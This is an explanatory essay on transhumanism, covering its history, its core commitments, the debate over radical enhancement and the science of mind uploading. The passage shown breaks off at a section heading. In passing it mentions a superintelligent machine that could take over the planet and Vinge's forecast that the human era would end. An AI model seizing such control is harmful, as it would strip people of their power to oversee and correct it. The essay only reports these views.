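# Transhumanism and its shift toward humans merging with AI or being succeeded by it

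## What transhumanists believe and where the movement came from

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, limited intelligence and death. Its supporters treat it as a philosophy of life, a social movement and a field of study. The modern movement formed between the late 1980s and late 1990s, largely in California and on internet mailing lists. It grew out of scattered groups interested in life extension, space colonisation, freezing the dead and artificial intelligence.

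Transhumanism combines a forecast with a value judgement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998), a post to one of those mailing lists, as the idea that technology will dramatically transform the human condition and that using rational methods to overcome our biological limitations is a good thing. A person can accept the forecast and reject the judgement, and many opponents do. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Bostrom observed that "bioconservatives", who oppose using technology to expand human capacities, worry more that enhancement will succeed than that it will fail.

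### From Huxley to the Extropians

Bostrom's history of transhumanism begins with Gilgamesh, the Sumerian king who sought a herb of immortality, and continues through the Renaissance and the Enlightenment. Some of these predecessors fit well. The Marquis de Condorcet speculated in the eighteenth century that the human lifespan might have no fixed limit, and the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted in 1923 that genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter. But Bostrom co-founded the movement's main organisation, and a long history like this is partly something members assembled in hindsight.

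Many accounts credit the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) traces his use of it to a 1951 lecture and notes that the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall had used the word in 1940. Some accounts date Huxley's use to 1927, an error that appeared in the first printing of Bostrom's history and that Bostrom later corrected.

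Huxley's best-known statement is the 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, reprinted in the journal *Ethics in Progress* in 2015. In it, Huxley compared humanity to someone suddenly appointed managing director of evolution, who never asked for the job and cannot refuse it. The job was to realise human possibilities as fully as possible, and Huxley thought most people lived far below their capacity. His remedies were education, pleasanter towns, techniques of spiritual development and a policy to slow population growth. Huxley, a eugenicist, also wanted "quality of people". The essay does not discuss machines that alter the body or brain. He described the goal as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", but he also expected an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man. He did not explain how both could be true.

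The later movement probably did not grow out of Huxley's essay. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, Max More says that he and his circle coined the word independently and that Huxley's usage came to light years later. More has an interest in saying so, but a small piece of evidence supports him. On 24 April 1998, Thom Quinn, who had just helped draft the movement's founding declaration, sent fellow transhumanists a message titled *The first transhumanist*, asking whether any of them were familiar with Huxley's writing.

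A more direct ancestor is F. M. Esfandiary, a futurist who later renamed himself FM-2030 and who taught classes on "New Concepts of the Human" at New York's New School for Social Research in the 1960s. He used "transhuman" to mean a "transitional human", a person whose technology, values and way of living link present humans to the posthumans to come. A posthuman is, roughly, a being whose capacities far exceed any human's. His 1989 book *Are You a Transhuman?* contained questionnaires that scored readers on how much they travelled, how they had altered their bodies and how far they rejected traditional family life. Bostrom raises an objection that is hard to answer, which is that nobody explained why cosmetic surgery and frequent air travel would bring a person closer to posthumanity. In current usage "transhuman" means an intermediate form between human and posthuman, while a "transhumanist"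 is someone who holds the philosophy, and most transhumanists do not claim to be transhuman.

More supplied the movement's philosophy. Born Max O'Connor in Britain, he moved to California and in 1988 launched *Extropy* magazine with Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow. "Extropy" was a metaphorical opposite of entropy and meant a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. In a 1990 essay, More defined transhumanism as a family of philosophies that seek to continue and accelerate "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form". The Extropy Institute followed in 1992, and its conferences and mailing list brought together people who had been working on life extension, cryonics and computing with little contact between them. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians crammed into an apartment in Culver City and called them a loose association of programmers,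 philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians.

### The World Transhumanist Association and its Declaration

In early 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian thinker, founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted one organisation for transhumanists of all political views, and a version of the philosophy that academics could take seriously, since critics had found some earlier gatherings cultish. The sociologist James Hughes became secretary after a meeting in 2001 and built a network of local groups. By 2005 the association had only about 3,000 members, spread across more than 100 countries. After the Extropy Institute closed, the association, renamed Humanity+, became the movement's central body.

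Transhumanism's founding text is *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), written by 22 people. When Bostrom announced the first version that April, he said it would "have to do for now". Later authors have rewritten it more than once, so it matters which version a reader has. Bostrom appended a seven-point text from 2002 to the original printing of his history of transhumanism, while the later edition carries the eight-point text that the Humanity+ board adopted in March 2009.

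Most of the changes made the text more cautious. In 2002 the drafters declared that technology will radically change humanity and foresaw "redesigning the human condition", but in 2009 they envisioned the possibility of "broadening human potential". They also removed a sentence arguing that openness to new technology serves people better than bans, and added a warning that "not all change is progress" and a demand for heavy funding to reduce existential risks, meaning risks that could end intelligent life or permanently ruin its prospects. The 2002 text had already mentioned extinction as a possible tragedy, but the 2009 text gave it higher priority.

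Both versions favour the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial intellects, and neither proposes that AI should replace humanity.

### Core commitments

Transhumanists disagree about many things, and More doubts that anyone could write a definition they would all accept. But five claims recur across the movement's main documents.

1. Human nature can be improved. Humans as they now exist are an early stage and have no special claim to stay as they are. More rejects the common charge that transhumanists want to make people perfect: the aim is improvement without an end point.
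2. Ageing and death are problems to solve. Natasha Vita-More (1983), in *The Transhumanist Manifesto*, which she last revised in 2020, classes ageing as a disease. Some transhumanists also sign up for cryonics, the freezing of legally dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them.
3. People may choose their own bodies and minds. More's term for freedom over one's physical form is "morphological freedom". The choice includes saying no: Bostrom (2003), in the *Transhumanist FAQ*, wrote that society should equally respect those who remain unenhanced.
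4. Reason and technology are the means. Transhumanists look to science and experiment, not to faith or a higher power, and they count psychological methods and the design of institutions as technology in a broad sense.
5. Minds other than human ones matter morally. A being's standing depends on qualities such as sentience and intelligence, and its species is irrelevant. An animal, a cyborg and a machine with similar qualities deserve similar treatment.

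The list rests on a prediction that Bostrom (1998), in *What is Transhumanism?*, called the Technology Postulate. He hypothesized that several changes on the scale of superintelligent machines, vastly longer lives or mind uploading will become feasible within about seventy years, and he accepted that events could refute this. Max More thinks transhumanism needs only a general expectation of continued progress, without dates. That makes the philosophy harder to refute but gives people less reason to act on it now.

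The claims about ageing and choice concern people who already exist, who would live longer and decide what to become. The claim about non-human minds would apply equally in a world with no humans left. Taken alone, it gives no reason to prefer a future of enhanced people to one of equally happy machines. More's 1990 definition also leaves this open because its subject is "intelligent life", whereas the FAQ refers to improving "the human condition". Much of the later dispute over AI depends on which of these claims a transhumanist cares about most.

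### Humanism, posthumanism and the camps within

Secular humanists and transhumanists both trust reason, care about individual welfare and refuse to wait for supernatural help. Humanists, as More describes them, rely on education and culture to improve people, while transhumanists would also alter human biology, even if the result could no longer accurately be called human. By this test, Huxley is closer to the humanists, although he called his creed transhumanism.

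Academic "posthumanism" is distinct from transhumanism, despite the similar name. It is a current in the humanities that criticises human-centred thought, the habit of setting "the human" apart from, and above, animals and machines. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology's *Transhumanism* (2022) places transhumanism within this broader "posthuman turn", and the two overlap in denying that only humans count. But posthumanist critics want to change how people think about the human, and many distrust the Enlightenment picture of the rational, self-directing individual. Transhumanists approve of that picture and want to improve the individual's brain. Bostrom argues in his FAQ that a new self-conception does not make anyone posthuman, and that only radical changes to brains and bodies could.

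The movement began on the libertarian side of politics. Early Extropian principles included "spontaneous order", the idea that good social arrangements arise without central direction, though More had replaced it with "open society" by 1998. Hughes, who surveys the factions in IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, became the leading voice of the democratic wing. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he argued that governments should regulate enhancement for safety and make it available to everyone, not only the rich. More says the democratic wing became as prominent as the libertarians in the decade or so after the 1990s. Most transhumanists have no religion, but some groups are religious. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ and the Transhumanist Declaration* presents the Declaration as one of the association's two official position documents. More suggests that Mormon belief fits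 transhumanism unusually well because it allows humans to rise toward godhood. Another strand, led by Pearce, wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in every animal capable of it.

### Why artificial intelligence was there from the start

Two ideas gave AI its place in the programme. One is substrate independence, the claim that a mind depends on how its parts are organised rather than what they are made of. It rests on functionalism, the theory in philosophy of mind that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. For example, seeing drops on the window causes the belief that it is raining, and that belief, together with a wish to stay dry, causes a person to pick up an umbrella. If the belief is nothing more than this pattern of causes and effects, then anything with the same pattern has the belief, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. In More's example, surgeons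 replace a brain's neurons one at a time with synthetic parts that do the same work. Functionalism implies that the same mind could persist throughout.

Critics sometimes accuse transhumanists of believing in a soul that can exist without the body. Max More answers that a functionalist mind always needs some physical system to run on, but not a particular one. A harder objection is that performing the right functions may not be enough for conscious experience. Bostrom granted in 1998 that moving a mind to a computer works only on certain assumptions about consciousness and personal identity, and transhumanists disagree about those assumptions. The premise that minds can run on computers matters to the movement's history because it supports two separate hopes, that humans might move to computers and that minds that were never human might exist there.

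The other idea is superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Bostrom's FAQ distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. Weak superintelligence is a human-like mind running very fast. If it ran a thousand times faster than normal, the world would seem to move a thousand times more slowly. Strong superintelligence is qualitatively smarter than a human mind. Bostrom points out that a dog's brain would not become a human intellect no matter how much it was sped up, and human brains may have similar limits.

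In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion", which Bostrom's history quotes. A machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. Those machines could design better ones again, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The argument works only if each round of improvement does not become so much harder than the last that the process stalls, a premise Good left unstated in the passage. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended". When the thirty years ended in 2023, no AI had yet outperformed the best humans in all areas.

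Transhumanists took up these ideas early. *The Extropian Creed* lists the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec among the well-known names behind the Extropians. Superintelligent machines come first among the ten prospects in Bostrom's 1998 essay, ahead of longer lives and uploading. By 2003 his FAQ recognised "singularitarians", who put the creation of smarter-than-human minds at the centre of their transhumanism. But AI had more rivals for transhumanists' attention then than it does now. The same texts gave at least as much weight to molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build things atom by atom, which transhumanists expected to repair frozen bodies and scan brains for uploading. The FAQ reported a common guess that the first such machine might be built around 2018, give or take a decade, but none existed by 2018.

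Early enthusiasm was also conditional, and in a 2001 postscript to his essay Bostrom wrote that the goal was not "technology instead of humanity, but technology for humanity". In the history, four years later, he argued that building a machine capable of destroying the human race could be regarded as a crime against humanity if it was done without thorough risk analysis and adequate safeguards. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology summarises transhumanists as expecting conscious machines that eventually make "fleshy humans obsolete". Some did expect that, but the summary leaves out the aims set out in the movement's main documents. According to the FAQ, many transhumanists hoped to become superintelligent themselves, either by uploading and then improving the upload or by augmenting their biological brains step by step with drugs, implants and software.

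## Radical enhancement and the idea of the posthuman

Philosophers use the term "enhancement" for using medicine to do more for healthy people than keep them healthy. Anyone who hopes to become superintelligent gradually, through better drugs, genes and implants, assumes this is possible. Much of the debate over enhancement in the 2000s concerned modest cases such as taller children and stronger athletes. Transhumanists wanted much larger changes, and arguments that hold for modest cases often don't apply to them.

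### Therapy, enhancement and radical enhancement

Therapy cures or prevents disease, or repairs an injury. Enhancement improves a capacity in someone who has nothing wrong with them. Radical enhancement raises a capacity far beyond that of any living person.

Therapy and enhancement are hard to separate. A vaccine gives a healthy body a resistance it lacked, which sounds like enhancement, but its purpose is to prevent disease. Growth hormone is even harder to classify. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), the political philosopher Michael Sandel describes how American doctors prescribed it from the 1980s for children whose bodies made too little. Some parents then asked why it should matter whether a boy was short because of his hormones or because his parents were short. By 1996, 40 percent of prescriptions were for uses that regulators had not approved. Regulators later approved the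 drug for healthy children on the basis of height alone, if their projected height was in the bottom one percent.

Embryo selection fits neither category well. A clinic tests several embryos from one couple and transfers one. This changes which child the couple has, but it doesn't increase anyone's capacities, because the chosen embryo already had its genes. Selecting against a fatal disease resembles prevention and selecting for height resembles enhancement, but a single round of selection is not radical in either case, since the couple could have had the same child by chance.

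Radical enhancement could come about through therapy alone. Suppose that doctors learned to cure cancer, heart disease and dementia, and then to repair the cell damage behind them, so that a patient could live a healthy life of 500 years. Each step would count as ordinary medicine. Yet the patient would live about four times as long as Jeanne Calment, who had the longest human life on record, at 122 years, and lost much of her vigour well before the end. Someone who approves of every cure but opposes radical life extension therefore has to say which cure should be the last. For the transhumanist programme, the size of a change matters more than whether a doctor would call it treatment.

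### What counts as posthuman

The most precise definition of the posthuman also turns on size. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, calls a being posthuman if it has at least one "general central capacity" greatly exceeding the maximum that any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three such capacities:

- healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body;
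- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention, and also the ability to appreciate things like music, humour and mathematics;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people.

A person needs only one such capacity to count as posthuman. Someone of average intelligence who stayed vigorous for 500 years would qualify, but a champion athlete with the latest prosthetic leg would not. Bostrom admits that emotion is the hardest of the three capacities to measure. He suggests that there may be valuable feelings our brains cannot have, and compares us to children who cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love.

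The definition does not require human ancestry, so taken literally, it would cover a mind that had the relevant capacities but had never been human. This is why Bostrom defends two separate theses. The first is that some posthuman ways of living would be very good. The second is that it could be very good for *us* to become posthuman. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, believing that wonderful posthuman lives are possible but that no human has a self-interested reason to pursue one.

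### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People already want longer health, better minds and richer emotional lives, and they go to great trouble to get them.
2. Those best placed to judge a high level of some capacity usually want still more of it.
3. We have no reason to think that the value of these capacities runs out just where the human range ends.
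4. So some posthuman lives would probably be very good.
5. A human could become posthuman while remaining the same person and keeping most of what she cares about.
6. So becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive.

To show that people value healthspan, Bostrom relies more on what they do than on what they say. They buy cars with airbags and demand higher pay for dangerous work. In one survey only 27 percent said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 percent of the same respondents thought it would be worth a strict diet, regular exercise and no smoking to get there. Bostrom suspects that people gave the first answer partly to appear to have accepted death. Another possible explanation is that respondents had to go by their own expectations of old age, which are mostly bleak, in the first question, while the second described the habits of someone who stays healthy.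 On either explanation, many people want a longer life if they can have it in good health, which is all Bostrom needs to show.

The evidence from good judges is more open to doubt. Most people who reach 90 with their minds intact want another year, and Bostrom treats them as better authorities than their younger selves. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 percent would not have given up any time in exchange for excellent health. But these people were judging their current year or one more, and nobody has lived long enough to judge the four-hundredth. On cognition, Bostrom says that gifted people seem at least as eager to improve as others, though he acknowledges relying on anecdote and personal observation. He also notes a confound, which is that people may have become good at music because they already cared more about it.

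He appeals to our ignorance to extend the argument beyond the human range. Posthumans could think more thoughts and feel more kinds of emotion, so the set of lives open to them is enormously larger than ours. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley and hears from a traveller about plains, lakes and forests beyond it. It would be odd for the tribe to assume that the valley already held everything worth having. This supports the claim that *some* posthuman lives are very good, but a larger set of possible lives also includes more bad ones, and its size doesn't show how to reach the good ones.

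Even if a posthuman life would be good, becoming posthuman is good for us only if we survive the change, a question a later section takes up. Bostrom thinks survival is most plausible when the changes are gradual and freely chosen, when they add to old abilities without replacing them, and when the person keeps her memories and many of her relationships. He compares the change to growing up. An adult differs from the infant she once was far more than most people differ from their friends, yet we do not think maturing was bad for her. If humans normally matured into posthumans, he argues, we would regard a failure to do so as a misfortune.

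Bostrom presents all this as a plausibility argument that new information could overturn. He also sets aside whether posthumans are feasible, what it would cost to create them and what they would do to society. Someone could therefore accept both theses and still oppose every actual programme of enhancement as too dangerous.

### The reversal test

Many people feel that raising human intelligence would turn out badly even if the method were safe. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposed a way to check whether that feeling comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. Psychologists have good evidence that the bias is common. In one study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with very reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred what they had, and 5.7 percent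 chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58.3 percent preferred their own service, and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable one.

To apply the test, one asks a person who thinks that raising a trait would have bad consequences overall whether lowering it would be good. Almost nobody wants to make the population slightly less intelligent. So a person who also opposes making it slightly more intelligent must hold that today's average has better long-run consequences than the levels just above and just below it. If we plot those consequences against average intelligence, this means the curve has a peak at or very close to today's average. Curves usually have few peaks, so it would be quite a coincidence if evolution and history had left us at one, and whoever thinks they did should explain why.

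The status quo can sometimes be defended. Evolution, for example, has probably set the ratio of heart size to body size about right. Bostrom and Ord doubt that the same holds for intelligence, because literacy and abstract reasoning matter more now than they did on the savanna, and because evolution favours reproduction over happiness. A larger brain also used to require scarce food and make birth more dangerous, but more plentiful food and caesarean sections have eased both constraints. The cost of switching can also justify the status quo, which is why the United States might reasonably keep its non-metric units. But new school curricula would be a one-off expense, and the benefits of greater intelligence would last.

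Opponents of enhancement can also appeal to risk. Bostrom and Ord answer that enhancement could also bring unexpected benefits, and that a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to acquire human intelligence could not have foreseen music or medicine. The example is only partly reassuring, because the tribe could not have foreseen nuclear weapons either, and *Australopithecus* is extinct. Bostrom and Ord argue more convincingly that a more intelligent population might also be better at preventing disasters, so forgoing enhancement carries risks too.

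Bostrom and Ord add a second thought experiment, the double reversal test, to deal with all of these replies at once. A chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists offset it with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount, and almost everyone would approve. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, and people will become cleverer than they ever were unless somebody deliberately poisons the water again. If that would be absurd, they argue, then the higher level of intelligence must be better, and we have a strong reason to use the therapy even if no chemical ever appears. Part of the absurdity surely comes from the thought of poisoning people, which most of us would reject whatever it did to average intelligence. Bostrom and Ord accept that the two cases may differ in this way, and claim only that the consequences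 are the same.

The test does not support every change. Making everybody four inches taller would bring little benefit and would require new doors, clothes and cars. Bostrom and Ord also concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, which are the ones transhumanists most need it to support. A small step up and a small step down can both make things worse only if the curve peaks within a very narrow interval, which is unlikely, whereas for huge steps the peak only has to lie somewhere in a wide interval, which is quite believable. A person can therefore consistently favour an extra ten points of IQ and oppose a leap to minds that no human could follow. Taking small steps and repeating the test after each one avoids the problem, but nobody can promise in advance that the steps will lead all the way to the posthuman.

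### Equal rights and human dignity

When *Foreign Policy* magazine asked eight thinkers to name the idea that most threatened human welfare, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism. His essay, *Transhumanism* (2004), argued that equal rights depend on the belief that all humans share an essence that matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. Societies took centuries to extend those rights to everyone. Fukuyama asked what rights people would claim if they modified that essence, and what would be left for the rest. He also warned that our good traits are linked to our bad ones. In his view, people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, so removing one trait would unintentionally alter others.

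Bostrom replied the same year in *Transhumanism: The World's Most Dangerous Idea?* (2004). He broke the argument about rights into three assumptions: that a human essence exists, that only beings who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would destroy it. He thinks the first is doubtful and the second false, because a conscious visitor from space with a moral sense would matter as much as we do. Fukuyama could rescue the second by defining the essence broadly, as the capacity for moral agency, but the third would then fail because longer lives and better memories would not take that capacity away. A reply in Reason magazine similarly argued that if engineers found a gene for suicidal depression and switched it off, the next generation would be no less human than the many people today who never suffer from depression.

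I think this succeeds against Fukuyama's philosophy and leaves much of his politics standing.

Equal rights were written into law when no group could outthink everyone else, and they might not hold if posthumans could. Bostrom addressed this worry in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), a response to the legal scholar George Annas and two co-authors, who had predicted that posthumans and ordinary humans might try to exterminate each other. Bostrom replied that the tallest 90 percent of the population could already gang up on the shortest tenth, but laws and institutions stop them. He also expected a continuum of differently modified people rather than two hostile species. But tall people need others' cooperation as much as short people do, while a vastly more intelligent being might not need it. Bostrom made an exception for such cases, writing that anyone creating a being that could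 take over the planet, such as a superintelligent machine, would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations.

The same essay responds to a worry about what posthumans would be like, raised by Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics. Kass predicted that mastery over human nature would end in "utter dehumanization", and cited the drugged and contented citizens of *Brave New World*. Bostrom objects that Aldous Huxley's characters are not posthuman, since their rulers deliberately stunted most of them. He also distinguishes two meanings of dignity. The first is moral status, the right to a basic level of respect. He argues that extending it to new beings need not take it from anyone, just as giving women the vote did not make men less than citizens. The second is a quality of nobility or excellence that people have in different degrees, and posthumans could have more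 of it than we do. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* accuses him of borrowing the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's account of dignity as a quality while ignoring the passages in which Kolnai warned against just such a world.

### Designed children and the value of the given

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to genetic enhancement because of its effect on the child. He argued that people need to see their lives as their own work, and that someone who knew her parents had programmed her genes might no longer be able to. She could not contest or reject her genome as she could her upbringing. Her relationship with her designers would also be unequal, because they had made a decision about her that she could never make about them. Habermas accepted genetic intervention against grave disease, because parents can presume that the child would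 consent.

Bostrom replies that the child would have as much choice over her life as if chance had picked her genes, and more if the changes made her healthier or more capable. He notes that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer psychologically on learning of their origins. Sandel, who opposes enhancement, agrees with him about autonomy, because nobody chooses her own genes and a child without a designer still gets hers by lottery. These replies answer the fear of lost options well, but they are weaker on the unequal relation between parent and child, because a parent, unlike a lottery, has intentions for the child. Parents who chose only broadly useful traits, such as good health, would impose less of a plan than parents who set out to produce a violinist. The objection concerns parents who decide for their children, and does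 not apply to adults who choose to enhance themselves, which is the case most transhumanists had in mind.

Sandel's own objection covers adults too. He objects to the "drive to mastery", the wish to remake everything, including ourselves, to suit our purposes. People who have it lose the sense that their talents are partly a gift. He expects three harms. Parents would no longer learn humility from having children they did not choose. Responsibility would grow until it became a burden, so that a coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. And the successful would feel less obligation to the poor, because they would stop thinking of their abilities as luck. Sandel accepts medicine, which in his view lets natural capacities flourish. He also thinks that parents already push their children too hard and should control them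 less. He is therefore not simply defending the status quo, and Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass their test.

The philosopher Guy Kahane, in *Mastery Without Mystery* (2011), argues that Sandel confuses mastery with wilfulness. Parents who use technology to give a child a better life are responding to something outside themselves, the child's welfare, rather than imposing an arbitrary will. A couple who wanted to assert their whims might as well choose traits at random, as nature does. Kahane adds that if chance in reproduction were valuable, we could have more of it by assigning spouses by lottery or making contraception fail unpredictably, but nobody wants that. He also argues that people who want to forbid a technology are themselves trying to control the future, perhaps out of fear of losing control.

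Kahane's reply seriously weakens the claim that enhancement expresses a vice. It does not settle Sandel's prediction about solidarity, which concerns how people would behave. The prediction looks doubtful for children, since a girl whose parents bought her a good memory did no more to earn it than a girl who inherited one. It is more plausible for adults who pay for their own improvements and see their neighbours decline to do so.

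### Would we still care about what we care about now?

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar is an unusual critic of radical enhancement because he had earlier defended what he called "liberal eugenics", in which parents may choose their children's traits while the state stays neutral. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepted moderate enhancement but rejected the radical kind, arguing that much of what we value depends on our being roughly the sort of creatures we are. Friendships, sports, stories and projects matter to people who share certain limits. Someone whose mind went far beyond those limits might see her marriage and her life's work as we see a toddler's games. She might be delighted with the change, but her delight would come from new standards, so it gives the person deciding today little reason to want the change.

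Bostrom considers a similar thought in his paper on becoming posthuman, though he does not mention Agar there. He grants that becoming posthuman could be bad for some people, such as a Mr Bloggs whose deepest commitment is to a wife who strongly wants him to stay human. But he says most of us have no such commitment and could keep our promises better with longer lives and better minds. A developed taste also need not destroy a simple one, since a listener who has learned to enjoy Schoenberg may still enjoy folk songs. In an earlier essay, *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom gave a more theoretical answer based on the philosopher David Lewis, who held, roughly, that something is valuable for us if we would value it once we were fully acquainted with it. If that is right, some of our present ideals may already point to ways of living that our biology makes impossible, and a person could become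 posthuman out of loyalty to her own values.

This answer assumes that someone who has become fully acquainted with posthuman life can still judge it on our behalf, which Agar doubts. The comparison with growing up helps Bostrom less than it did before, because a child joins her parents and most other people in adulthood, while the first radically enhanced person would leave everyone behind. The objection would be much weaker if people were enhanced gradually and together. Its strength also depends on which capacity changes. Fifty extra years of health would threaten few attachments, whereas a mind as far above ours as ours is above a dog's would threaten nearly all of them. Agar's argument therefore does not affect Bostrom's first thesis, and it counts against the second mainly where the change in cognition is large and fast.

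### What biology can do so far

Nothing in current medicine comes close to a posthuman capacity. In embryo screening, a company reads each embryo's DNA and combines the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, a statistical prediction of a trait. In 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began selling predictions that included intelligence. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that picking a couple's top-scoring embryo would add, on average, only about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height. Better scores can raise those figures, but parents can only choose among the embryos they have.

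Gene editing has advanced further as treatment. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a life-threatening liver disorder with an editing therapy that they had designed for his mutation in about six months. In a small trial the same year, a therapy that switches off one gene in the liver roughly halved harmful cholesterol at the highest dose. Such a treatment could one day protect people who are not yet ill, as a vaccine does. But these therapies alter one gene, whereas intelligence depends on thousands of variants, most with tiny effects that scientists cannot yet determine. Editing embryos would pass changes on to later generations, and in May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on such heritable editing.

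Cell reprogramming bears most directly on ageing. Researchers briefly switch on genes that are active in early embryos, which can make old cells behave like younger ones without losing their function. Macip and colleagues reported in 2024 that the technique roughly doubled the remaining lifespan of very old mice. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company Life Biosciences to begin a first human trial, in people with damaged optic nerves. The trial mainly tests safety in the eye, and no one has shown that reprogramming lengthens human life.

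Even if laboratory research succeeded quickly, it would take a long time to change people. A child from an embryo chosen in 2026 will reach adulthood in the mid-2040s, and proving that a treatment adds decades of healthy life could itself take decades. By contrast, AI developers released stronger models every few months in 2025 and 2026.

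## Mind uploading: the procedure and the state of the science

Mind uploading would avoid the slow pace of biology by moving a person's mind into a computer, where it might run faster than a brain and engineers could edit it directly. The usual proposal is whole brain emulation, in which researchers would build a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Philosophers dispute whether such a model would be conscious, or would be the same person. It is also unclear whether anyone can build one, though neuroscientists have made measurable progress on parts of the problem.

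*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. A simulation only has to produce the right behaviour. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly but would probably invent an answer if a friend asked about a childhood event the diary left out. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

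### From a living brain to a running model

The standard procedure destroys the brain, because imaging it finely enough means cutting it up.

The first step is to stop decay, which begins within minutes once blood stops flowing. The best-studied method is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published in 2015. Technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels to bond proteins together and hold the tissue in place, then add antifreeze and cool the brain for storage. According to *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), the method preserves the connections between neurons and probably keeps most large molecules in position, but it halts all activity and lets the brain's electrical and chemical gradients dissipate. No known technique could revive the brain afterwards. McIntyre later co-founded Nectome, which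 proposed performing the procedure on terminally ill people under anaesthetic. Nectome acknowledged in 2018 that this would kill them, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its work with the company that year after neuroscientists objected.

Next, machines cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. The images are sharp enough to show synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, but reveal little about which receptors and ion channels they contain. Expansion microscopy provides some of this information. Researchers swell the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can pick out the synapses and proteins they have labelled.

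Software then lines up the slices and follows each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two, and people have to find and correct these errors, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

To run the map, modellers need to know what each neuron does with the signals it receives. In one of the simplest models, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, the voltage $V$ across a cell's membrane changes according to

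$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R I$$

where $I$ is the incoming current, $R$ is the membrane's resistance, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the resting voltage and $\tau$ sets how fast charge leaks away. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets, and each neuron downstream receives a pulse whose size depends on the strength of the synapse. Even this crude model needs four numbers for every neuron and another for every synapse, and an image of dead tissue shows none of them directly. Researchers hope to estimate them from things that do show up, such as the size of a synapse or the type of cell. They would first have to learn how structure relates to activity in animals whose living brains they had also recorded.

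A computer must then update every neuron many times per simulated second. The synapses must also change with use, or the emulated person could never learn. The scan does not reveal the rules for these changes.

Finally, the emulation needs a body or a simulated world. Programmers have to turn light and sound into activity in sensory neurons, and activity in motor neurons into movement or speech. Nobody knows how much of the body the model must include. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of the fruit fly's entire nervous system. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally.

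### Moravec's gradual replacement

Hans Moravec, an AI researcher associated with the Extropians, described a different route in *Mind Children* (1988). The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon opens her skull and measures a thin layer of cells at the surface of the brain. A computer models that layer, and the surgeon connects the model so that it can take over the layer's function. The patient presses a button to switch between tissue and model. Once she notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until the skull is empty and the computer does all her thinking.

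Moravec's version appeals to people who think survival requires an unbroken mental life. It also lets the surgeon test each model against the living cells it will replace, which is impossible with a preserved brain. But every model has to run in real time as soon as the surgeon switches it on, and each simulated neuron has to exchange signals with thousands of living ones. A team working from a preserved brain could spend years on the scan and run the result slowly.

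Current instruments fall far short of what Moravec's surgeon would need. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, by late 2025, no one had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while telling individual cells apart. In humans, surgeons using a single high-density probe had recorded about 100 neurons at a time.

### How much detail, and how much computing

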